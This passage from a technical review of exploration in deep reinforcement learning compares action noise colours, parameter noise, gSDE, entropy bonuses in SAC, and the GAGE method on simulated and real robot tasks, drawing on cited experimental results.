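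López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, measured this effect on a simulated Fetch robot arm driven by noise alone. Over 50 steps, the gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. The commands also became much smoother, with jerk (measured here by how abruptly the difference between consecutive actions changes) falling from 2.35 with white noise to 0.12 with red.

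Independent noise becomes less effective as the control rate rises, because more perturbations cancel in the same period. In *From Ticks to Flows*, Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris (2026) show that for a one-dimensional system in continuous time, the variance of the noise must grow as 1/Δt to keep its effect as the time step Δt shrinks. A robot that sends commands ten times as often would need noise with a standard deviation about 3.2 times as large, which could exceed its motors' limits.

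But correlated noise can push a robot to the edge of its workspace or knock it over. It takes the agent further from the states its policy would visit, so more of its data comes from situations the policy would avoid.

### What happened when researchers varied the noise?

Hollenstein and colleagues carried out one of the largest studies of action noise, with 14,400 training runs. They trained DDPG, TD3, SAC and a version of SAC that added noise to the mean action instead of sampling from the policy. The six tasks were Mountain Car, swinging up a pendulum, Reacher, Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah. All except Mountain Car ran in PyBullet, a physics simulator similar to MuJoCo. For each task and algorithm, they tested Gaussian and OU noise at five scales (σ = 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.7), each under three schedules, with 20 runs per combination.

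Mountain Car, where doing nothing is a local optimum, showed the clearest contrast between the two noises. When the researchers drove the car with noise alone, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.6 and OU noise with σ = 0.5 gave nearly the same average return (−30.2 and −30.4). When they trained DDPG, TD3 and SAC with these noises, the agents learned to reach the top with OU noise but not with Gaussian noise. The car has to push in one direction for a while before reversing, and Gaussian noise, which is independent at each step, changes direction too often.

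In the main experiment, the advantage of OU noise depended on the algorithm. At σ = 0.5, SAC finished with an average return of 23 with Gaussian noise and 92 with OU noise, but TD3 reached 94 with either. Larger Gaussian noise also helped SAC, whose final return rose to 60 at σ = 1.3.

Averaged over all six tasks, neither type of noise produced significantly better policies than the other. OU noise was better on Hopper and Mountain Car, and Gaussian noise was better on Reacher. The scale of the noise usually mattered more than its type. On Walker2D, raising the scale of Gaussian noise from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1.7 lowered SAC's final return from 1,883 to 1,233 to 383. TD3's return fell less over the same range, from 2,001 to 1,228.

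The researchers also measured state coverage, which is how evenly the noisy agent's states were spread over all possible states. The table gives the rank correlations (from −1 to 1) of the average test return during training with coverage and with the noise scale. The last column is the share of the variation in returns that the noise scale explained.

| Task | Return and coverage | Return and noise scale | Variation explained by scale |
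|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.66 | 0.44 | 26% |
| Pendulum swing-up | 0.00 | 0.12 | 12% |
| HalfCheetah | −0.58 | −0.26 | 15% |
| Hopper | −0.35 | −0.60 | 66% |
| Walker2D | −0.66 | −0.49 | 61% |
| Reacher | −0.87 | −0.38 | 18% |

Agents that visited a wider range of states performed worse on the four tasks whose dense rewards guide the agent well. Most of a walking robot's possible states are awkward or fallen postures, so an agent that spreads its time evenly over all states gets little practice near a good gait. Wider coverage helped on Mountain Car, where the agent has to find a reward that its early feedback does not point to.

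These correlations do not prove that wider coverage itself lowers returns. Noise that widens coverage also disrupts the agent's movements, and the schedules can lower coverage and raise returns at the same time. The overall correlation between return and coverage was −0.50 across all the schedules but only −0.03 when the noise stayed constant.

Two of the schedules multiplied the noise by a factor that fell from 1 to 0 during training, either in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve. Compared with constant noise, each significantly improved average performance on four of the six tasks and made results more consistent between runs on four tasks. With Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.5, for example, the linear schedule raised SAC's final return from 1,856 to 2,471 on HalfCheetah and from 979 to 1,840 on Hopper. However, it lowered DDPG's return on HalfCheetah at every scale of Gaussian noise.

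Shrinking the noise probably improves results because large perturbations help an agent find a reasonable policy but then make it harder to refine. It also brings the data closer to what the current policy would produce, which should reduce extrapolation error. The pricing seller benefits from shrinking deviations for a similar reason, although its deviations never reach zero because it has to keep learning. A training run ends at a known time, so its noise can safely fall to zero.

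Hollenstein and colleagues recommend starting with small noise when the reward is well shaped and a short horizon is enough to judge an action. They recommend larger or correlated noise when the motor is too weak to reach the goal directly or the reward leads the agent away from the goal. Very small noise is also risky, because results at σ = 0.1 varied widely. They suggest starting with σ between 0.1 and 0.9.

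### Is pink noise a good default?

White noise explores too locally on some tasks and OU noise wanders too far on others, which suggests trying something in between, such as pink noise. *Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) compared noises of different colours using SAC and MPO, another off-policy algorithm with a stochastic actor. Pink noise significantly outperformed white noise, OU noise and other alternatives on a wide range of tasks, and the paper recommended it as the default. According to López and Cruz, it performed about as well as an "oracle" that used the best constant colour for each task. Tuning the colour for each task would therefore have gained little.

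López and Cruz tested this recommendation on four robotic manipulation tasks. They trained SAC with seven constant noise colours and 42 schedules that changed the colour gradually, with 30 runs per method on each task. The rewards were sparse, so the agents also used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a successful attempt at the goal it actually reached.

On the simplest task, moving the gripper to a target, the success rate averaged over training was 0.55 with white noise, 0.67 with pink and 0.66 with red. This task accounted for most of the overall benefit. On the task of picking up and placing a block, 15 of the 48 coloured strategies learned significantly more slowly than white noise, possibly because correlated noise keeps the gripper open or closed for too long. No strategy had a significantly higher success rate at the end of training.

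In these experiments, agents trained with red noise learned about as efficiently as those trained with pink noise, with 40% less jerk. The episodes lasted 50 to 100 steps, compared with 1,000 on the Control Suite, so red noise had less time to carry the robot away. López and Cruz therefore recommend red noise for short manipulation tasks but accept that pink noise may still be better for long ones.

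The colour at the end of training had no significant effect on learning. By then, SAC had usually reduced the spread of its actions, so noise of any colour changed its behaviour less. However, *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López and Cruz, 2026) reports that raising β from 0.7 to 0.9 during training, to imitate changes in babies' movements, performed marginally better than any fixed colour.

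The best noise colour may differ for on-policy algorithms. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) found that PPO learned best with noise between white and pink. PPO improves the average reward of its noisy policy, so the noise affects the goal of learning as well as the data. *Pink Noise LQR* examines this effect in linear-quadratic control. For a fixed linear policy, the colour of the noise does not change the average trajectory, but it changes the average cost and therefore which policy is best.

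### Noise in the policy's parameters

An agent can also explore consistently by changing its policy for a while instead of disturbing each action. It adds noise to the actor's weights θ at the start of an episode:

aₜ = μ(sₜ; θ + ε)

When noise is added to a controller's parameters and held fixed for an episode, the same state always produces the same action until the episode ends. Raffin (2026) illustrates this in the workshop talk *Exploration in Continuous Control RL* with a controller whose command is K_p times the position error plus K_d times the error's rate of change. Adding noise to K_p and K_d makes the controller stiffer or softer for the whole episode. If noise raises K_p from 2 to 2.5, an error of 0.3 produces a command of 0.75 instead of 0.6 (leaving out the K_d term), and this difference shrinks smoothly as the error does.

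*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) applied this idea to DQN, DDPG and TRPO, an on-policy predecessor of PPO. Parameter noise outperformed ordinary action noise, especially on tasks with extremely sparse rewards. In large networks, a small change to some weights can alter the actions a lot, while a larger change to others may have almost no effect. The 2017 method therefore measures how much the noise changes the actions and adjusts the noise scale accordingly.

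State-dependent exploration is a compromise between disturbing actions and disturbing weights. The agent leaves the actor alone and adds the output of a separate random function of the state:

aₜ = μ(sₜ) + ε(sₜ; θ_ε)

State-dependent exploration computes noise as a function of the state, drawing the function's parameters θ_ε at random and then keeping them fixed for a while. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) developed a generalised version for deep networks, called gSDE. Earlier versions kept the same function for a whole episode, which limits the variety of actions when episodes are long. With gSDE, the agent draws a new function every n steps. At n = 1 the noise changes at every step, as ordinary action noise does, and a larger n makes exploration smoother.

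gSDE computes the noise by multiplying a random matrix by the last layer of features in the actor network. The noise in any one state therefore has a normal distribution that the agent can calculate. This lets SAC and PPO, which need the probabilities of their actions, use gSDE and adjust the size of the noise during training.

### Smoothness against return

Raffin and colleagues compared several types of noise by training SAC for a million steps on four PyBullet tasks, with ten runs for each type. They tested the policies without noise and measured how abruptly actions changed during training. This measure, the continuity cost, is 0 if the action never changes and 100 if it jumps from one limit to the other at every step. The table gives the average return, with the continuity cost in brackets.

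| Exploration | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2,562 (2.6) | 2,600 (2.0) | 1,661 (1.8) | 2,216 (1.8) |
| Independent Gaussian | 2,994 (4.8) | 3,394 (5.1) | 2,434 (3.6) | 2,225 (3.6) |
| OU | 2,692 (2.9) | 2,849 (2.3) | 2,200 (2.1) | 2,089 (2.0) |
| Parameter noise | 2,834 (2.9) | 3,294 (2.1) | 1,685 (2.2) | 2,294 (1.8) |
| gSDE, new function every 8 steps | 2,850 (4.1) | 3,459 (3.9) | 2,646 (2.4) | 2,341 (2.5) |
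| gSDE, every 64 steps | 2,970 (3.5) | 3,160 (3.5) | 2,476 (2.0) | 2,324 (2.3) |
| gSDE, every episode | 2,741 (3.1) | 3,044 (2.6) | 2,503 (1.8) | 2,267 (2.2) |

gSDE with a new noise function every eight steps reduced the continuity cost by 15% to 33% compared with independent noise. Its returns were higher on three tasks and slightly lower on HalfCheetah. OU noise was even smoother but had lower returns than independent noise on all four tasks.

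Agents without noise achieved nearly the same return as agents with independent noise on Walker2D, 86% as much on HalfCheetah, 77% on Ant and 68% on Hopper. Raffin and colleagues attribute this partial success to the shaped rewards. The policy also changed after every episode as the agent learned, so even an agent without noise tried new actions.

López and Cruz got much worse results from gSDE. Agents using it learned more slowly than those using white noise and finished with a lower success rate, and their commands had more jerk than those from red noise. But López and Cruz drew a new function only once per episode, whereas Raffin and colleagues got higher returns on three of their four tasks with a new function every eight steps. The tasks and rewards also differed, so the two studies do not give a single ranking of gSDE and coloured noise.

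### Why is jerky noise a problem on real robots?

Jerky actions wear out a real robot's motors and can break its parts, whereas in simulation they carry no penalty unless the designer adds one. Real machines also act as low-pass filters, responding much more to slow changes in a command than to fast ones. A motor pushed left and then, a fraction of a second later, right may barely move, so the robot shakes without exploring much.

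Raffin and colleagues tried independent noise on a robot's flexible neck, which four tendons pull into position. They had to stop early because the rapid changes in force were damaging the tendons and would have broken them. They then trained two policies for two hours each, one with gSDE and the other with independent noise passed through a smoothing filter. Both learned to follow a test path with average errors below 3 mm in position and below 4° in orientation. The policy trained with filtered noise moved much less smoothly, with an average change between steps of 0.38°, compared with 0.20° for gSDE and 0.16° for a controller engineers had built from a model of the neck.

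SAC with gSDE also taught an elastic four-legged robot to walk in about eight hours of practice and, in less than 30 minutes, taught a small radio-controlled car to drive around a track. Neither robot's training used a simulator or a filter. gSDE was not compared with other noise on these robots, so the results show that it is practical there but not that it is the best choice. The evidence for red noise on real robots is weaker, because López and Cruz worked only in simulation and calculated jerk from the commands rather than from the arm's movement.

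### Noise in many dimensions

None of these methods directs the noise toward actions that are likely to be useful. This matters more when a robot has many joints. Suppose an agent could improve its policy by changing 21 joint commands in one particular combination. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and this useful direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√21, or about 0.2. Only about one random direction in 110 comes within 60° of the useful one, compared with one in three in two dimensions.

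When each joint receives independent noise with σ = 0.1, the noise along the useful direction has a typical size of 0.1, however many joints there are. The total noise grows with the number of joints, reaching a typical size of 0.1 × √21 ≈ 0.46 for 21 joints, and the extra movement may unbalance the robot. If the designer reduces σ to keep the robot upright, the noise along the useful direction shrinks too.

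Random noise can still guide local improvement, because the critic can compare many slightly different actions. The number of joints is a much greater obstacle when the agent must find a distant action that works only if all the joints change together. If each of the 21 commands must move in the correct direction, independent noise gets all of them right about once in 2.1 million tries. Correlating the noise over time helps the agent keep going in whatever direction it has drawn, but doesn't make it more likely to draw the right one.

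### Thousands of simulated robots

Researchers now often train robot policies in thousands of simulations at once, so extra attempts take little time. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) adapts TD3 to this setting, using 128 to 4,096 parallel environments and batches of 32,768 transitions. It solved a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on a single graphics processor, whereas earlier algorithms had failed on many of the benchmark's tasks after 48 hours.

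Seo and colleagues suggest that randomness across the parallel environments makes the data more diverse, which offsets TD3's weak exploration. Their experiments show that more environments speed up training, but they do not separate the effect of better exploration from the benefits of more data. The researchers also gave different environments different amounts of noise, an idea that had helped an earlier algorithm, and found no significant gain. Allowing noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 helped.

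Much smaller noise worked best for a later system that controls all of a humanoid's joints. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) drew the standard deviation of FastTD3's noise from between 0.01 and 0.05. This fits the argument that noise on many joints is disruptive, but it is not a clean test, because the later system also set each action's range from the joint's physical limits. The same standard deviation may therefore produce a different movement.

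The simulator also varied the robots' mass, friction and terrain and pushed them every few seconds, so they ended up in many different postures even when their actions had little noise. Two types of real humanoid robot then walked using the resulting policies. All the exploration had taken place in simulation, where jerky actions could not damage a robot.

The choice of noise still matters when many environments run in parallel. *Colored Noise in PPO* found that more strongly correlated noise became beneficial as the number of environments grew. Running more copies of a narrow policy mostly produces more data about the same actions. In the two-peak task, even 4,096 copies of the narrow policy at the lower peak would take about 1.4 million years to try an action near the higher peak.

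The later humanoid experiments also compared FastTD3 with FastSAC, a version of SAC for parallel simulation. FastSAC was slightly better in several walking tasks and learned a long dance faster. Seo and colleagues suspect the difference comes from exploration, because SAC learns how much randomness to use in each state, while TD3 relies on noise the designer chooses in advance.

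## Does rewarding or enforcing randomness prevent premature convergence?

An agent can learn how random its actions should be instead of using noise set by the designer. If it learns this from reward alone, it usually becomes less random. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that algorithms that raise a policy's expected return tend to shift probability towards greedier actions, which reduces exploration. Convergence is premature when the policy narrows around a local optimum before the agent has tried anything better. To prevent this, the designer can reward the agent for staying random or limit how narrow its policy may become.

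### The best policy when randomness earns reward

The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(π(·|s)) = −∫ π(a|s) log π(a|s) da

For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this equals log σ + 1.42. Halving σ therefore always lowers the entropy by 0.69, and the entropies of independent joints add up. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the entropy, multiplied by a weight α called the temperature, to the reward at every step:

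J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + αH(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

To find the best policy in a single state, imagine moving a little probability from one action to another. The objective rises if the second action has a higher value of Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s). At the best policy no such move helps, so this quantity must be the same for every action. Calling it V(s) and solving for the policy gives

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α ), where V(s) = α log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/α) da

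V(s) is the value that makes the probabilities integrate to 1. In the two-peak task with α = 0.1, the top of the higher peak would be e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely as the top of the lower one. As α approaches zero, all the probability moves to the best action.

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same formula holds over many steps if Q includes future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. The agent then favors states where it can act randomly later.

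SAC's actor is a Gaussian, so it can only approximate this policy. Training minimises the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a), which brings the Gaussian as close as possible to the ideal policy in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

### SAC's temperature and entropy target

A suitable α depends on the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving α. It also changes during training as the agent learns to earn more. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let the designer choose a minimum average entropy, H_target, and have SAC adjust α to maintain it. The agent repeatedly takes a small step in α that reduces

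J(α) = α × (average entropy of the policy − H_target)

α falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as the usual method. The target applies to the average over states, so the policy can be almost deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere.

The entropy target stays fixed throughout training. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation* that a fixed target may be too low for exploration at the start and too high for precise control at the end. A common target is minus the number of action dimensions. For a Gaussian well inside the action limits, this means a standard deviation of about 0.09 per joint, close to the 0.1 that designers often choose for added noise. In the two-peak task, an agent at the lower peak could meet this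 target and still have almost no chance of trying the higher one. SAC usually starts with a wider policy, so it would have to find the higher peak before the policy narrowed.

In Haarnoja and colleagues' experiments, SAC with automatic tuning roughly matched DDPG, TD3 and PPO on the easier tasks and clearly beat them on the harder ones, including a humanoid with 21 action dimensions. This supports SAC as a whole, but the algorithms differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of entropy.

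### When is a Gaussian policy exactly right?

*Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou, 2020) solved the maximum-entropy problem exactly for linear-quadratic control. In the simplest case, the reward depends only on the action u and equals −(N/2)(u − u\*)², where u\* is the best action and N sets how quickly the reward falls as u moves away from u\*. The exponential formula then gives a Gaussian with mean u\* and variance α/N.

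The result is similar when the reward also depends on the state. The mean is exactly the action that would be optimal without the entropy bonus. It changes with the state but not with α. The variance is the same in every state:

σ² = α/(N − k₂D²)

Here D measures how strongly the action amplifies random disturbances, and k₂ is the curvature of the value function, which is negative. Exploitation therefore affects only the policy's mean, and exploration affects only its variance. If larger actions make the system more unpredictable, the best policy adds less randomness of its own.

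Wang and colleagues also calculated how much ordinary reward the agent loses by exploring. In the simplest case, a variance of α/N reduces reward by an average of (N/2) × (α/N) = α/2 per unit of time. With future rewards discounted at a rate ρ, the total loss is α/(2ρ). They proved that the total is the same in the general case, whatever the system's dynamics.

Much of this simplicity depends on the reward having a single, symmetrical peak. With other reward shapes, an entropy bonus can change the preferred action as well as the spread around it. The variance also stays constant however much the agent has learned. In linear-quadratic control, noise that shrinks as t^(−1/4) achieves √T regret, and to reproduce it the designer would have to lower α in proportion to 1/√t.

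### How can a bonus remove a local optimum?

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, distinguish two effects of exploration bonuses on algorithms that follow an estimated slope of the return. A bonus can smooth the objective so that local optima disappear, and it can make the estimate more likely to point uphill.

The table illustrates the smoothing with the two-peak reward. It lists the average reward plus the entropy bonus for four Gaussian policies, with the bonus set to zero at a standard deviation of 0.1.

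| Centre | Standard deviation | Average reward | With bonus, α = 0.1 | With bonus, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

At α = 0.1, widening the policy at the lower peak still lowers the objective, so the agent stays there. If α is above about 0.22, every small increase in spread raises the objective, so the policy widens enough to smooth over the valley and can move towards the higher peak. But at α = 0.25 the objective is higher if the policy stays wide, so the designer has to lower α again before the policy will narrow.

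Bolland and colleagues found the same conflict in a simulated valley with two floors. A car starts on the higher floor and receives more reward the lower it is, so it should cross the hill to the lower floor. The policy has only two parameters, so they could map the whole objective. They tried one bonus for the entropy of the actions and another for the entropy of the positions the car visits. The table gives the return, excluding any bonus, of the policies at the peaks of each objective.

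| Bonus | Weight | Return at the highest peak | Return at the local optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| Action entropy | 0.01 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Action entropy | 0.1 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Action entropy | 0.5 | 64.1 | none left |
| Position entropy | 0.05 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Position entropy | 0.1 | 71.7 | none left |
| Position entropy | 1 | 68.6 | none left |

An action-entropy weight of 0.5 removed the local optimum, but the policy that maximised the new objective returned only 64.1, hardly more than the original problem's local optimum. Position entropy worked much better, but the agent must estimate how often its policy visits each position, which is difficult in large problems. Bolland and colleagues connect this trade-off to Ng and colleagues' theorem on reward shaping. A bonus guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every task cannot also remove the local optima.

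They illustrate the effect on estimated slopes with a sparse reward. An agent in a corridor of 15 tiles receives 100 for reaching the far end, and the policy's only parameter is the probability of choosing to go right. The return has no local optimum. But the agent estimates the slope of the return from eight attempts of 100 steps each, and if none reaches the end, the estimate is exactly zero. An entropy bonus gives the agent a slope to follow until it starts reaching the reward.

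Dense rewards rarely produce a slope of zero, so the second effect should matter less with them. But a narrow policy can still get stuck at the lower peak because it almost never samples the higher one.

### What entropy does not measure

Entropy depends only on the spread of the policy, not on what the agent has already learned. If the critic gives two actions the same value, the maximum-entropy policy makes them equally likely, even if the agent has tried one a thousand times and the other never. Wang and colleagues warn that entropy bonuses can be ineffective, and cite the combination lock, a simple problem where only one sequence of actions leads to the reward. If each of 20 steps offers two choices, a completely random agent finds the right sequence about once in a million attempts.

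*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* proposes scoring a policy by the best reward it would obtain over several attempts, given the agent's uncertainty about the rewards. Suppose one action always earns 5, and another earns either always 0 or always 8, with equal probability. With one attempt, the first action is better on average. With two attempts, trying each action once gives an expected best reward of 6.5, while repeating the first gives 5. If the agent knew that the second action earned 0, it would gain nothing by trying it.

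An agent can also keep its entropy bonus while it stops exploring the joints that matter. The entropies of independent joints add up, so a policy can reduce one joint's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05 and make up for it by raising another's from 0.1 to 1, even if the second joint hardly affects the reward. In two of Yan and colleagues' robot tasks, the average spread of PPO's policy first fell and later grew without limit, although performance had stopped improving. They suspect that the agent was adding randomness to joints it did not need for its current behaviour.

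### Tasks that require precision

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that an entropy bonus can make the wrong policy optimal. In its smallest example, the agent first chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, where an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other action earns −20. Zero or a positive number leads to a bad state, where every action earns −1.

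The agent should clearly choose the good state and act precisely. With α = 1, however, the entropy bonus reverses the order:

- Good state: acting at random within the narrow safe range gives 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61.
- Bad state: acting at random over the whole range gives −1 + log 2 = −0.31.

SAC learned to choose the bad state, while PPO without an entropy bonus chose the good one. More data would not have helped SAC, because it had already found the best policy for its objective. In this example, the objective ranks the states correctly when α is below about 0.87, but for any fixed α, some rewards would still mislead the agent. Zhang and colleagues also proved that adding suitable intermediate states to any task can make the maximum-entropy policy arbitrarily bad without changing the truly optimal policy, though this does not show that the failure is common.

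They then compared SAC, using a fixed temperature of 0.2, with PPO on six tasks. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor by setting the speed of each rotor, and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC did better on Hopper, on balancing a two-link arm, and on a navigation task with a wall between the agent and its goal. Automatic temperature tuning helped on some of the tasks where SAC had failed, but SAC still did not outperform PPO on them.

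The navigation task is a clear case of premature convergence with a dense reward. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal, and a single large step can take it past the end of the wall. PPO's policy moved in front of the wall and narrowed there, while SAC learned to go around it.

PPO and SAC differ in more than entropy, so Zhang and colleagues also modified SAC. They trained one critic with the entropy bonus and another without it. When the two critics' estimates for the actions in a state differed greatly, the actor followed the critic without the bonus. This largely corrected the vehicle's and quadrotor's behaviour, which is better evidence than the comparison with PPO that the bonus had caused the problem. The method must compare the critics across many actions in each state, which is impractical when there are many joints.

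### GAGE: a limit that falls as performance improves

Yan and colleagues' method, GAGE, removes the entropy bonus and sets a minimum standard deviation for every joint:

σ_min = σ₀(1 − g)

Here g is the agent's recent performance as a fraction of a target. With σ₀ = 0.5, the minimum standard deviation is 0.4 when the agent achieves 20% of the target and 0.05 when it achieves 90%. If the policy network outputs a smaller value, the agent uses the minimum instead. Unlike an entropy bonus, this rule does not let high randomness in one joint make up for low randomness in another. Where possible, g includes only the reward for the actual task, such as moving at the requested speed, and leaves out auxiliary rewards for staying upright or saving energy.

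In the two-peak task, this feedback can be very sensitive to σ₀. Suppose the target is 1, and the agent starts at the lower peak and follows the slope of its average reward. With σ₀ = 0.5, the minimum settles near 0.34, which is too small to remove the local optimum. With σ₀ = 0.6, the minimum rises to about 0.43 and the agent moves to the higher peak. Its reward then increases, and the minimum gradually falls towards zero. With σ₀ = 0.75, the agent also moves, but its randomness holds the average reward at about 0.45, which keeps the minimum at 0.41, so the policy never becomes precise.

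### Five robot tasks with dense rewards

Yan and colleagues designed five simulated tasks with dense rewards and strong local optima:

- A humanoid with 21 joints walks sideways along a tightrope 10 cm thick.
- The same humanoid dribbles a football at 3.5 metres per second.
- The humanoid turns cartwheels.
- A robot dog with 12 joints climbs a sloping beam 10 cm wide.
- A four-legged "ant" balances a two-metre pole on its body while rolling a ball under its feet.

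PPO with GAGE solved all five tasks at σ₀ = 0.5, while PPO with its default settings failed. Each method was run with five random seeds. PPO's standard deviation fell quickly at the start of training, as the agent collected the easier rewards for surviving and saving energy. The dog, for example, learned to stand still on the beam and then stopped exploring. Setting σ₀ to 0.75 worked slightly better for the dog, but σ₀ = 1 made the robots' behaviour too random.

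Yan and colleagues also tuned PPO's entropy weight separately for each task, trying eight values. Tuning helped considerably on four tasks but made no noticeable difference on the dog task, and GAGE still did better than the tuned PPO on all five. The best weights ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0139, so a weight that suits one task may be far too small or large for another.

Changing the entropy weight over time did worse than the best fixed weight on every task. Schedules that reduced the standard deviation directly did much better, and a cosine schedule often matched GAGE on individual tasks. GAGE was the best method overall, but these results suggest that much of its advantage comes from controlling the standard deviation directly rather than from linking it to performance.

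Yan and colleagues found that rewarding novelty did not solve the tasks. They tested random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to predict the outputs of a fixed random network and rewards the agent for reaching states where the prediction is poor. RND made PPO's policy narrow more slowly but sometimes reduced performance. On the dog task, they tried five weightings of the task and novelty rewards, and all failed. A likely reason is that most unfamiliar states for these robots are falls and other failures.

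### Action penalties and performance targets

Designers often penalise large actions by subtracting a coefficient times the sum of their squares. This also discourages exploration, because independent noise with standard deviation σ raises the expected sum by σ² for each joint. For 21 joints with σ = 0.5, the noise alone lowers the expected reward by 0.05 per step at a coefficient of 0.01 and by 0.42 at 0.08. In the dribbling task, the weight on the robot's speed is only 0.3, so under a strong penalty the policy can gain more reward by reducing its noise than by learning to dribble.

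PPO was very sensitive to this coefficient, even with a tuned entropy weight. On the dribbling task, its average return, excluding the penalty, was about nine times as high at 0.01 as at 0.04. GAGE remained reliable from 0.005 to 0.04 on every task. At 0.08, both methods performed poorly on dribbling and the balance beam.

However, GAGE needs a reasonable target. When the designer does not know the maximum reward, Yan and colleagues suggest basing the target on an existing agent's return. They tested targets from 0.1 to 10 times the best return of tuned PPO. At 0.1 and 0.25 times, GAGE failed to learn useful behaviour on four tasks, because the agent reached the target while still performing badly and could then narrow its policy. At 10 times, performance also fell, because the minimum randomness stayed too high for the policy to settle. Between these extremes, GAGE did at least as well as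 tuned PPO.

### HumanoidBench

Yan and colleagues also replaced SAC's entropy bonus with GAGE and tested it on 12 HumanoidBench tasks. They compared it with ordinary SAC and MaxInfoSAC, a version that also rewards the agent for gaining information. Final returns were comparable on most tasks, but GAGE did better on running over hurdles, climbing stairs and a high-bar exercise. On walking and running, GAGE reached MaxInfoSAC's final performance in 40% as many steps.

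The advantage was smaller here than on the five tasks designed to contain strong local optima. Before the comparison, the researchers had improved both competing algorithms by lowering the critic's learning rate and limiting the size of its updates. These changes roughly doubled returns on standing and walking and raised them about fivefold on running. On those tasks, the way the original algorithms trained their networks had limited returns much more than the lack of a better exploration rule.

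Yan and colleagues expect GAGE to be less useful with sparse rewards. Its exploration is still undirected, and even a very random policy may never find a reward to learn from.

### Policies with several peaks

When the critic has two peaks, a Gaussian policy must either cover one peak or spread over the valley between them. A policy with several peaks can keep trying both good actions without wasting many attempts on the bad ones in between. Such a policy also matches the exponential formula, which can have as many peaks as the critic.

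Soft Q-learning, an algorithm by Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, trains a network to turn random numbers into samples from that distribution. They argued that an agent that learns several ways to do a task is less likely to settle on a poor one, and reported better exploration in simulated tasks with several good solutions. But Haarnoja and colleagues later found that soft Q-learning learned more slowly than SAC on the standard benchmarks and reached lower returns, even though SAC's policy has only one peak.

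Diffusion policies, a newer way to represent several peaks, start with a random action and refine it in steps, so different starting points can lead to different peaks. Yan and colleagues report that Dong and colleagues (2025) found only a marginal improvement from such policies on the MuJoCo tasks. A policy can also divide each joint's range into separate settings and learn a probability for each setting. Tang and Agrawal (2020) found that such policies outperformed Gaussian ones on most MuJoCo tasks. With GAGE, however, this advantage often disappeared, and Gaussian policies learned more efficiently on all three humanoid tasks. Yan and colleagues conclude that the earlier advantage came mainly from avoiding premature convergence.

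A more flexible policy can keep several good actions in use, but it won't concentrate probability around a good action whose value the critic underestimates.

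## Does acting on an optimistic value estimate explore better?

TD3 and SAC take the lower of two critics' estimates to curb overestimation, but this also lowers the values of actions on which the critics disagree, often ones the agent has rarely tried. The actor then avoids those actions, so the agent doesn't collect the data that would settle the disagreement. Optimistic methods instead raise the values of uncertain actions, at least when the agent is choosing what to try next.

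### How pessimism narrows a policy

Suppose the two critics value a familiar action at 40 and 40.4, and an unfamiliar one at 38 and 46. The unfamiliar action has the higher average (42 against 40.2) but the lower minimum (38 against 40). An actor trained on the minimum will move towards the familiar action, even if the unfamiliar one is really worth 42.

Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) call the result pessimistic underexploration in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*. In their illustration, the agent starts with a broad policy, and its lower estimate of value rises to the left. The policy moves left until it reaches a peak in the estimate that doesn't exist in the true value. The policy narrows there, so the agent stops trying actions far enough away to reveal the mistake.

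SAC's entropy bonus keeps the policy from collapsing completely, but it doesn't make the agent explore more around a peak whose value is uncertain. At a rounded peak, the ideal policy's variance is the temperature divided by the curvature. The lower peak in the two-peak task has a curvature of 15, so at a temperature of 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.08. If the critic overestimated this curvature by a factor of four, the standard deviation would fall to 0.04, and the agent would explore less even though only more exploration could correct the error.

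An estimate that is too high hinders exploration less than one that is too low. Suppose the true value keeps rising to the left of the actions the agent knows well. An estimate that is accurate at those actions and never below the true value must also be higher somewhere to the left, which gives the agent a reason to try actions there. An estimate that is too low can fall to the left as soon as the data run out, which discourages the agent from exploring there.

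Ciosek and colleagues looked for pessimistic underexploration in SAC agents learning the Ant task. They picked six random states from several training runs and plotted the critics' lower estimate along a random direction through the policy's mean. In one state, a narrow policy sat on a peak of the estimate. The plots omit the true action values, so they cannot show that this peak was false, and six states are too few to show how often the problem occurs.
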